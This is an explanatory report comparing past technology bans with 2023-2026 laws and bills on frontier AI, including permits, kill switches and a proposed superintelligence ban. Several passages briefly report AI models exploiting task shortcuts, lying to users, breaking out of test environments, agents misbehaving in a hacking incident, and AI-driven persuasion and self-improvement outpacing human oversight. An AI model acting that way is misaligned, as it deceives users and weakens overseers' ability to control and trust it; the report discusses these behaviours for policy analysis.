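| Anti-personnel mines, 1997: banned by most states | Yes: lost lives and limbs | ? Some destroy themselves | ? Soldiers disagreed | Yes: a person sets them off | Yes: they stay in the ground | No: about 160 million stored | Yes: injured civilians |
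| Heritable editing, 1997: banned in Europe's convention | Yes: descendants inherit it | ? Errors may become rare | Yes: testing helps most couples | ? Mitochondria disputed | No: edited children look like others | Yes: nobody could do it | Yes: fear of eugenics |
| Mitochondrial donation, 2015: licensed in Britain | Yes: daughters pass it on | ? No British births yet | No: some women had no alternative | Yes: separate DNA | Yes: licensed clinics | Yes: no treatments yet | ? Milder than for editing |
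| Live police face scanning, 2024: banned in the EU, with exceptions | ? Release is possible, lost privacy may not return | Yes: it scans every passer-by | ? Later searches often suffice | ? How much delay counts | ? Officers can hide the source of a tip | ? Some forces wanted it | ? Opinion divided |
| Undressing tools, 2026: banned in the EU | ? Copies keep circulating | Yes: for dedicated sites | Yes: little lawful use | ? Consent needs judgment | ? Public sites, hidden owners | Yes: mostly small websites | Yes: sexual humiliation |
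| Autonomous weapons, 2013–26: not banned | Yes: death | ? Some attack only equipment | No: they work despite jamming | ? A working description only in 2026 | No: software hides the difference | ? Growing, few deployed | Yes: machines choosing whom to kill |

Twelve of these decisions were bans, four left the technology legal, and asbestos was banned in some cases and left legal in others. A technology's value fits the outcomes best. All four technologies that stayed legal were clearly valuable, while nuclear weapons were the only clearly valuable technology among the twelve that were banned. Whether harm was inseparable from use fits almost as well, since it clearly was for eight of the banned technologies and for none of the four legal ones.

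Most of the bans covered technologies that cause irreversible harm and can be clearly defined, but these features explain little about why governments banned them. Almost every weapon kills, so irreversible harm cannot explain why governments ban one weapon and keep another. Judgments about which harms are irreversible can also go out of date. An article in Just Security, an online law journal, cites rapid advances in treatment to dispute the Red Cross claim that people cannot recover from laser blindness. A clear definition is as useful for licensing a technology as for banning it, and three of the four legal technologies had one.

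Violations were clearly detectable in only four of the twelve bans. Governments often sign arms control agreements that lack formal verification. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties (2023)* counts over a dozen nuclear agreements that require it, but only two other major arms control treaties since the Second World War that do: the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which has lapsed. Detection seems to matter more to whether a ban works than to whether governments adopt one.

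Moral revulsion has rarely led to a ban when the technology was useful. Autonomous weapons disturb many people, but armies want them and no ban has followed. Revulsion isn't necessary either, since CFCs were banned even though hardly anyone was disgusted by their use in refrigerators. Mines Action Canada concluded from the ban on blinding lasers that public revulsion can get a weapon banned, but it also credits the ban's narrow scope with winning over many major powers.

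Low value and little investment often go together, since armies and companies do not spend much on things they have no use for, but in three cases they did not. Hardly anyone had invested in gene splicing or mitochondrial donation, but both promised a lot and stayed legal. CFCs supported a worldwide industry, but substitutes appeared and governments banned them. In all three cases, the decision matched the technology's value rather than the investment in it. Investment may mainly delay bans, which would explain why governments deadlocked over mines in 1995 but agreed on lasers at the same conference. Watts similarly reads the history of mines and cluster munitions as a reason for patience.

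Other pairs of features are much harder to separate. Asbestos is the only technology that clearly does irreversible harm and clearly does not provoke revulsion. Low value and inseparable harm, the two features that best fit the bans, clearly differ only for nuclear weapons. So these cases don't show whether lawmakers ban a technology because they can do without it or because safeguards cannot make it safe.

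### How much seventeen cases can prove

A good fit in so small a table may be luck. Suppose that a feature has nothing to do with bans and that half of all technologies have it. The chance that it is missing from all four technologies that stayed legal is (1/2)⁴, or one in sixteen. With seven unrelated features of this kind, the chance that at least one is missing from all four is

1 − (15/16)⁷ ≈ 0.36.

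With twelve features, as in Crootof's list, it rises to 0.54.

The choice of cases adds to the problem, because researchers tend to study successful bans. Suppose that 200 technologies disgust people and that lawmakers ban only the ten that are also useless. Anyone who studies just those ten will find disgust in every case, even though lawmakers banned only one in twenty of the technologies that disgust people. The table has the same fault, since it includes three times as many bans as legal technologies.

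People who score the features usually already know how each case turned out. In 1974, a scorer would clearly have marked CFCs as hard to give up, because nobody had a good replacement for them in refrigerators. Substitutes later changed that score, but they were partly a result of the policy the score is supposed to explain. Similarly, a century of treaties against gas has probably strengthened people's revulsion towards it. Studies also disagree on simple facts. Kelly, writing on The Technium, says Japan's gun ban lasted a century, while Scharre and Lamberth say it lasted about 250 years.

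Comparing the same technology at two dates avoids some of these problems, and it provides evidence against any theory that explains bans by a technology's features alone. Sweden proposed a ban on anti-personnel lasers to delegates in Geneva in April 1988 and again at a United Nations session in New York that June. According to a document in the ICRC's casebook, the proposal "met with no success in either instance". Governments adopted a ban seven years later, although the effect of a laser beam on the eye had not changed. Besides the campaign and its timing, the end of the Cold War may have helped.

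Human Rights Watch's *The Growing International Movement Against Killer Robots* (2017) credits civil society with driving the bans on blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch took part in these campaigns, so it is not a neutral judge, though the history of the American laser rifle supports part of the claim. Campaigners also have good reason to target weapons that governments might give up. If they do, campaigns will accompany successful bans even where they contribute little. The campaign against autonomous weapons is useful evidence because it targeted weapons that armies want, and it has not yet won a treaty.

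Great-power interests can explain both why a ban passes and why it lasts. In 1946 the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union refused, and one explanation, Hatz reports, is that it saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance. By 1968 each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. The bomb was no less useful or horrible than before, but the interests of the states that had it had changed. Great-power support is not essential, since the landmine treaty passed without the United States, Russia or China. But fear of Russia later led five members to leave that treaty.

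Studying failed attempts at bans would give researchers more of the contrast they need. Delegates discussed banning submarines in 1899 and again in 1921–22, when submarines were new and many people thought them an outrage, but no ban came into force. Studying technologies that nobody tried to ban would also help. Scharre and Lamberth note that the United States and the Soviet Union held back from neutron bombs without any formal agreement, so the absence of a treaty does not always mean armies wanted the weapon.

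A fairer test would start from a list of weapons made before anyone knew which would be banned. One such list is the agenda of a 1974 meeting in Lucerne, where government experts considered a range of conventional weapons. States later banned undetectable fragments, restricted incendiaries and left flechettes (small steel darts) largely unregulated. Researchers could have every weapon on the agenda scored from documents of the time by people who do not know what happened next. They could also count each attempt at a ban separately. Blinding lasers, which most of these studies count as a single success, would then count as failures in 1974 and 1988 and a success in 1995.

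## Laws and bills on frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

As of early December 2026, no law in Europe or the United States forbids a company to build a general-purpose model because it is too capable. The laws in force let companies train and release such models if they assess the dangers, publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The bans in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act cover particular practices, such as using AI to undress people in photographs, rather than a model's general ability. Legislatures are considering a wide range of proposals on frontier AI, and nobody knows which will pass. Proposals to pause or ban frontier AI began as open letters and have since become bills.

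### An open letter and a round of promises

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

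No leading AI laboratory announced a pause. The scientists who asked for a pause in gene splicing in 1974 succeeded before any company had a product at stake. By 2023, AI companies were competing for customers, and one that paused alone would have fallen behind.

In July 2023, seven companies promised the Biden White House that they would test models before release, let outsiders look for flaws and protect the trained parameters of unreleased models. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies went further and promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below an intolerable level. This was a self-imposed conditional ban, but each company decided what level was intolerable, and nobody could fine a company for breaking its promise.

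### The duties now in law

Most laws on frontier AI apply to models trained with more than a certain number of arithmetic operations. The number of operations used is a rough guide to a model's abilities, but a company knows it before training ends, when the finished model can't yet be tested.

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model is not dangerous enough for this category, and the Commission can add models that used less computation. A company with a model in the category must test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The company does not need approval before release, but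 the Commission can order it to withdraw a model from the market.

California's SB 53 relies more on disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and must follow it. Before releasing a new model, it must publish a report on the model and its risk assessment. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally, and it may not punish employees who report dangers. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The state laws share this "single incident" requirement, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out, so the same harm spread across many small incidents would not count.

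| Law | In effect | Trigger | Time to report a serious incident | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | Without undue delay | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties start at $500 million in annual revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
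| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A company with annual revenue of 50 billion euros or dollars risks a fine of €1.5 billion in Europe, but $1 million per violation in California.

Governors have twice blocked the rule that came closest to a ban. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature included a similar prohibition in the RAISE Act in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the text with the wording of SB 53, according to Transformer's *We’re in the dumbest timeline*, and the prohibition was dropped. A company can comply with SB 53 by publishing a weak framework and following it.

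*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, defends this approach, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. It also lists Illinois among the states that have enacted such laws. The argument is reasonable while regulators know less than the companies, provided somebody uses what the companies publish to write better rules. A coalition of advocacy groups thinks it is time to write those rules. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, published by ARI (2026), it wrote that transparency would "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards, and that auditing must be mandatory and independent.

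California Governor Gavin Newsom had signed bills on independent audits by mid-September, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). He then ordered officials to speed up the state's system of independent oversight.

### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary agreements. President Trump revoked his predecessor's order requiring companies to report their largest training runs, and around the start of June 2026 he set up voluntary federal reviews of new models. In September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House that contained four commitments but no dates. The companies and the administration's AI task force added the dates in December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

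By 31 December each company is to have an internal team monitoring safety, an external auditor under contract and a published timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

The accord sets no deadline for the audits themselves and carries no penalty. The companies also write the standards that their auditors will presumably use. Even so, the commitments may make later legislation easier to pass, because a company that already has an auditor cannot easily argue that hiring one is impractical.

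### Six federal proposals

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a cyber incident, which it called "unprecedented", involving two of its most advanced models. Days later, a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives prepared the AI Kill Switch Act (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). Stronger proposals followed over the next five months.

| Proposal | Main rule | Who checks the models | How the government could stop one |
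|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Permanent ban on superintelligence, and a pause in other advanced development | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Enforce the ban, or refuse approval for deployment |
| MONITOR Act | A licence for each advanced model | Independent organisations | Refuse approval for release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Binding safety standards, with possible limits on pace | Government evaluators inside the companies | Order from the commerce secretary |
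| FRONTIER Act, revised | Outside assessment without binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations | Order through the Commerce Department |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside assessment | Evaluators who certify themselves | Court order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies must be able to shut their models down | Companies report their own incidents | Order from the Department of Homeland Security |

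Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a predecessor to these bills, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the act would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before release.

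#### The ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar published their bill on 23 September. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The word "match" makes the definition broader than the usual one, which is AI that greatly exceeds human ability.

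The bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. It would also impose a moratorium on companies' other advanced work until a new cabinet department had opened and written its rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions.

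People who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

Sanders told reporters that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Casar said no other industry relies on voluntary commitments that companies base on their own tolerance for risk. Several employees of leading laboratories endorsed the bill, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). One of them, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said the present course would most likely end in existential catastrophe.

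The ban in the Sanders and Casar bill would be permanent, unlike the one proposed in a statement the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. The statement called for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be safe and the public strongly supported it. Under the bill, Congress would have to pass another law to lift the ban even if both conditions were met.

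#### Licences, standards and pace

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three main permitting bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*, written for Transformer, a newsletter that favours strong regulation. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

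The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would create a specific permit, the strict kind that nuclear power stations need. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current practice. Schiff had argued in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), that Congress had already failed by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves.

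The SAFE AI Act would go further by having government staff inside the companies test models before even internal use, which matters because a model can escape or do damage before anyone sells it. The bill would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read the oversight provision as a power to ban fully automated AI research. This resembles the adjustable cap that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend.

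Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Sara Jacobs, a Democratic sponsor, said that companies now write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, stressed clear rules, an outside check and room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

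#### How the FRONTIER Act judges safety

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which its sponsor has since revised, shows in detail how lawmakers might write an AI permit regime. It would create licensed "independent verification organizations". Each would submit a plan for assessing companies and show that it was independent of the industry. An organization could lose its licence if the models it verified turned out to be unsafe, unless it had found the problem and the company had failed to fix it.

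Companies would have to reduce a model's risks until its expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, counting both the probability and the size of each. This is nearly the same calculation as in the worked comparison of bans and permits, but it omits the option of a ban. Suppose an evaluator expects a model to bring $20 billion in benefits but thinks it might contribute to a disaster costing $10 trillion. If the chance is one in 1,000, the expected harm is $10 billion and the model passes. If the chance is one in 400, the expected harm is $25 billion and the model fails. Nobody can estimate the risk precisely enough to distinguish those two probabilities, so much would depend on how the regulator treated uncertainty.

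The July text also let officials raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. That is the wrong way round if training becomes more efficient. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would then take

(1/3)² × 10²⁶ ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵

in two years. A model can be among the most capable in the world and still fall below a fixed threshold.

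#### Anthropic's draft and the role of courts

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model. According to a summary in The Next Web, the department would have to prove an imminent catastrophic risk. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider an order's harm to the developer, its users and the public. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports a campaigner's complaint that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of not issuing an order.

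Requiring a court order would stop an administration from blocking a company's model for political reasons. Hashim himself thinks Anthropic was protecting itself against a capricious government. But it can be hard for an agency to persuade sceptical judges. The EPA failed to do so over asbestos in 1991, even after ten years of work, and an official trying to stop a dangerous model might have only days to prepare a case.

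The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and would never let the department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Hashim acknowledges that it had better provisions on security and escaped models than the FRONTIER Act did at the time. Anthropic called the draft's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would revise it.

#### The chances in Congress

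By 17 September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee in the House but none had reached the floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The Senate had no timetable for votes. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Democrats will control, but Trump could veto them. He has resisted calls for more oversight and describes AI as a race that the United States must win.

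### Three approaches in California

California legislators introduced more than a dozen AI bills on 7 December, the first day of their new session, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). The legislature is now considering a moratorium, a speed limit and a set of safety rules. All three respond to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models. Laboratories and safety advocates fear that this process could soon become too fast for people to supervise.

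According to Mowshowitz's commentary on the bills, *RTFB* (2026), SB 11 would impose an outright moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that would temporarily halt self-improving AI and require emergency shutdown plans, and SB 11 appears to be part of it.

SB 27, from Senator Josh Becker, would slow the work but let it continue. It would limit the share of a company's computing power that goes into AI research and development, set minimum spending on safety and security, and delay the use of each new model in building the next one. The state could also limit how fast or how far capabilities grow. Companies would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between safety research and advancing their models, and independent evaluators would check the reports. The governor's emergency services office could restrict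 deployment, according to White in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

A cap on the share of computing power a company may use for restricted work does not by itself limit the pace of that work. If the cap were 30 per cent, a company with 100,000 chips could use 30,000 for restricted work, and after buying another 100,000 it could use 60,000. The cap would slow a company that is moving chips from other work, but not one that keeps buying more, unless the state also used its power to limit capabilities directly. Companies could also label doubtful projects as safety research, and evaluators would have to decide whether the label was accurate.

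AB 1, from Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would strengthen SB 53. It would place independent evaluators inside the companies, treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk, provide for emergency shutdowns and lower the threshold to 10²⁵ operations, the same as Europe's. Mowshowitz expects AB 1 to pass in similar form and endorses both it and SB 27. He says he would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27 a year earlier, because he feared officials would carry it out badly or too aggressively, but now thinks the danger is urgent enough to take that risk.

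Becker said that AI was "just moving too fast" and that competition was overwhelming safety checks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke beside him, said that basic safety practices exist but companies will not adopt them for fear of falling behind. A common limit could solve that problem for the companies it binds. Attorney General Rob Bonta sponsors SB 27 and AB 1. Newsom and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, have expressed support for new rules, though not necessarily for the moratorium.

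### The main objections

#### Open-weight models

A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model after publishing it. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher, opposed SB 1047 in 2024 partly because she thought its shutdown requirement would discourage companies from publishing models, which would harm the universities and small firms that build on them. The same objection applies to kill-switch bills. Licensing before release is more workable because regulators can examine an open-weight model and block it before it is published, but a strict regulator might never approve one.

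Lawmakers have so far avoided special bans on open-weight models. The EU exempts many open models from some paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. The July text of the FRONTIER Act treats publishing a model's parameters as a change that requires a new risk assessment. This seems a sensible minimum, since publication removes every safeguard that depends on the company's control.

#### Delay

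Hashim and colleagues say timing is the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the rules would not apply for 18 months, and the most capable models could change a lot before then. Shortening the delay would give officials less time to write careful rules, and they would have to hire evaluators and set standards in a hurry.

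People who expect great benefits from AI worry that a pause would delay them. Casar said that his bill would not pause all AI and that he hoped for "medical breakthroughs". But the pause has no end date and would last until a department that does not yet exist had finished its rules. If officials were slow, or a hostile administration refused to write the rules, the pause could become a permanent ban without a vote, much as European approvals of genetically modified crops stopped for years.

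#### Competition with China

Some people in the technology industry told Casar that the United States should not pause without an international agreement. If American companies stopped while Chinese ones continued, they argued, the United States would lose the benefits without removing the danger. To address this objection, the bill would make it American policy to seek agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere, but the domestic pause would not depend on reaching an agreement.

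Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for AI safety, credited the sponsors with taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and Xi. The competition argument is weaker against audits and incident reports, which burden developers much less than a pause would. It also assumes that the first country to build superintelligence could control it, which supporters of a ban deny.

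#### Regulatory capture

Critics often suspect that large AI companies support regulation because small rivals could not afford to comply. Most of the proposals therefore apply only to large developers or the most powerful models. A sponsor of the FRONTIER Act said it would cover "only the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte. Mowshowitz makes the same point about the California bills and argues that they would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage.

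The exemptions can leave gaps. Under the July text, a company needed independent verification only if it had both earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. A laboratory that had raised $20 billion from investors but earned only $4 billion would not have needed verification, however dangerous its model was.

Companies can also benefit from regulation by keeping it weak. Anthropic's draft lets evaluators certify themselves, and the lawyer Charlie Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Licensing evaluators, as in the FRONTIER Act, reduces this danger. Government evaluators would avoid it because companies could not choose among them. But officials can become too close to the companies they supervise, or hope to work for them later.

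### Calls for red lines at the United Nations

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations published the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced at the UN General Assembly. The call urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what people must never do with it, and to enforce those bans robustly. Its organisers suggested examples, such as giving AI command of nuclear weapons or building systems that copy themselves without human control, but left the choice to governments.

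Red lines would leave most AI legal, so in principle they could be added to any of the permit regimes in the American bills. Governments might also agree more easily on a few extreme cases than on general safety standards. But these examples raise very different problems. A state can promise to keep humans in charge of its nuclear weapons without changing its AI industry, while a ban on self-copying systems would require rules for private laboratories.

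The UN has created a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, but neither can make binding law. Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. By early December, less than a month before the deadline, governments had not adopted the agreement the signatories wanted.

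## Frontier AI capabilities measured against the seven features

The campaigners who asked governments for red lines did not specify which AI capabilities to forbid. No single rule will suit every capability, since the same model can help a hospital design a drug and help a criminal break into hospital computers. Six capabilities need separate scores: help with biological weapons, cyberattack and code-breaking, automated AI research, acting against operators' instructions, mass persuasion, and superintelligence.

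### Help with biological weapons

In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models could design new proteins, a task biologists usually leave to specialised software. In laboratory tests, proteins based on the designs showed signs of binding to five targets, although specialised models had helped choose the candidates. Someone making a biological weapon would also have to grow a germ, keep it alive and spread it. Nobody can ethically test how far a model would help a novice do all this, so evaluators can test only parts of the task. There is therefore much less evidence about weapons than about protein design.

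Helping people make biological weapons has more of the features that went with past bans than the other AI capabilities do. Nobody can call back an epidemic once it starts, germ weapons have disgusted people for generations, and advice on making one has almost no lawful use or legal market. But it is hard to define what to ban and to detect violations. A question about how a virus spreads through the air may come from a vaccine designer or from someone planning to kill. A company can monitor its own servers for suspicious questions, but nobody can monitor what people ask a model they have downloaded.

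### Cyberattack and code-breaking

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September 2026 in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The attacks were faster and cheaper but not of a new type, and the agency thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Some agents have also caused trouble themselves. METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, has investigated how agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

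A ban on AI that can find software vulnerabilities would deprive defenders of a valuable tool, because security teams find holes in their own software by the same methods that attackers use. Whether a particular search is an attack depends on who asked for it and whether they had permission. Most stolen money can be repaid, but an attack on a hospital can kill patients.

Code-breaking differs because defenders can replace a weak cipher. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, according to *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026). The companies named no algorithms and saw no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect newer American standards, and both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards. A criminal or a foreign intelligence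 agency could have found the same weaknesses and told nobody, so a ban on looking for them might mainly stop the people who would warn others. But replacing a cipher does not protect messages that somebody has already recorded and can decrypt later.

### Automated AI research

AI laboratories increasingly use their models to build the next ones. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

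METR then examined the company from inside. Its researchers attributed 80 per cent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI, according to Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more chips to run their experiments. He uses a model in which

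progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45.

In this model, tripling research labour alone multiplies progress by about 1.8, while tripling computing power as well multiplies it by 3. The difference matters to lawmakers because a state can limit the chips a company uses for research, as California's SB 27 would, far more easily than it can limit how much help researchers get from an AI model.

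Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's own report on this risk did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey.

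On the other features, automated research looks much more like a technology that lawmakers would license than one they would ban. It is extremely valuable, few people find it repugnant, and companies have invested heavily in the computing power behind it. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). The research does no harm by itself, but the danger is that models will improve faster than people can check them. A limit on the speed of improvement could address that.

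### Acting against operators' instructions

By late 2025, AI models, especially those trained to reason at length, were exploiting unintended shortcuts in their tasks and lying to users despite their developers' best efforts, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

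Outsiders cannot easily tell how often agents misbehave inside the companies that build them. Anthropic proposes to publish measurements, including how well it can oversee its agents and intervene in what they do. It also plans to have independent evaluators verify its safety practices and report incidents.

Nobody wants this capability, but a ban on it could also block useful models. No company builds it on purpose, so a ban would have to cover any model whose maker cannot show that the model lacks it. At present, that could mean every capable agent. Lawmakers usually deal with an unwanted fault in a useful product through safety standards, recalls and liability. The capability is also hard to define, because an agent that works round a broken web form to finish its task may be showing initiative or ignoring a restriction.

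### Mass persuasion

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the power to restrain AI. Barnett warns that AI companies may use their own models to win public support for continued development. He cites one documented case in which a company apparently funded an AI-generated news site devoted to discrediting critics, as well as research including *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello et al., 2026).

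Persuasion is a poor candidate for a general ban. Charities, teachers and doctors all practise it, the advertising industry depends on it, and a ban on persuasive AI would restrict a great deal of lawful speech. People who have been persuaded can also change their minds again, although an election they voted in is rarely rerun. The EU's existing ban therefore covers only deceptive or subliminal techniques that cause significant harm, not persuasion in general.

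### Does the superintelligence ban cover present models?

Sanders and Casar would ban AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Whether current models qualify depends on which people a court compares them with.

The best frontier AI systems are probably more capable than an average adult. Few adults could design a new protein or lead any part of an AI laboratory's research.

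A company's lawyer could argue that the models do not yet match the experts they work with, because people still supervised that research and specialised software helped to choose the proteins. But the bill covers models that match experts on a broad range of tasks, not necessarily all, and models that somebody could easily modify to do so. A judge could reasonably find that it bans products already on sale, which is not how its sponsors describe it.

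The second part of the definition covers AI able to disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". "Undermining" might cover a successful propaganda campaign or the theft of state secrets. Nobody can safely run a conclusive test of whether a model could overthrow a government.

Better measurement would be of limited help. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI ability has no scale like temperature, where each unit represents the same amount. A legal limit at 20 per cent above human level would therefore have no fixed meaning. Companies used to cite tests their models failed as evidence that the models were not dangerous, but *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes how models have come close to full marks on many of those tests.

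Narrowing the definition to AI that greatly exceeds the best experts at almost everything would exempt current products, but officials might recognise a banned system only after somebody had built it. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem in their draft treaty by defining superintelligence loosely, as AI able to carry out the destruction of humanity, and having inspectors presume that any unauthorised AI development above fixed computing limits aims at superintelligence. Inspectors would then count computing operations instead of having to judge intelligence. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly pairs a broad legal definition with lists of chemicals for inspectors.

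How superintelligence measures up on the other features depends on whether anyone could control it, which is disputed. Supporters of a ban believe nobody could, so harm would be inseparable from use and the promised cures would be worth little. The companies building it expect to find adequate safeguards, in which case it might be the most valuable technology ever made. The seven features cannot settle this disagreement, because past bans covered things whose workings people understood better.

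### What a computing threshold misses

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. This weakens the case for the usual American threshold of 10²⁶, which California's SB 53 uses, because a rule that starts there does not cover those models.

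Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said that relying only on the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and it has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to burden Anthropic more than most developers because he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently. That makes the recommendation more credible, although the lower threshold would also cover smaller rivals.
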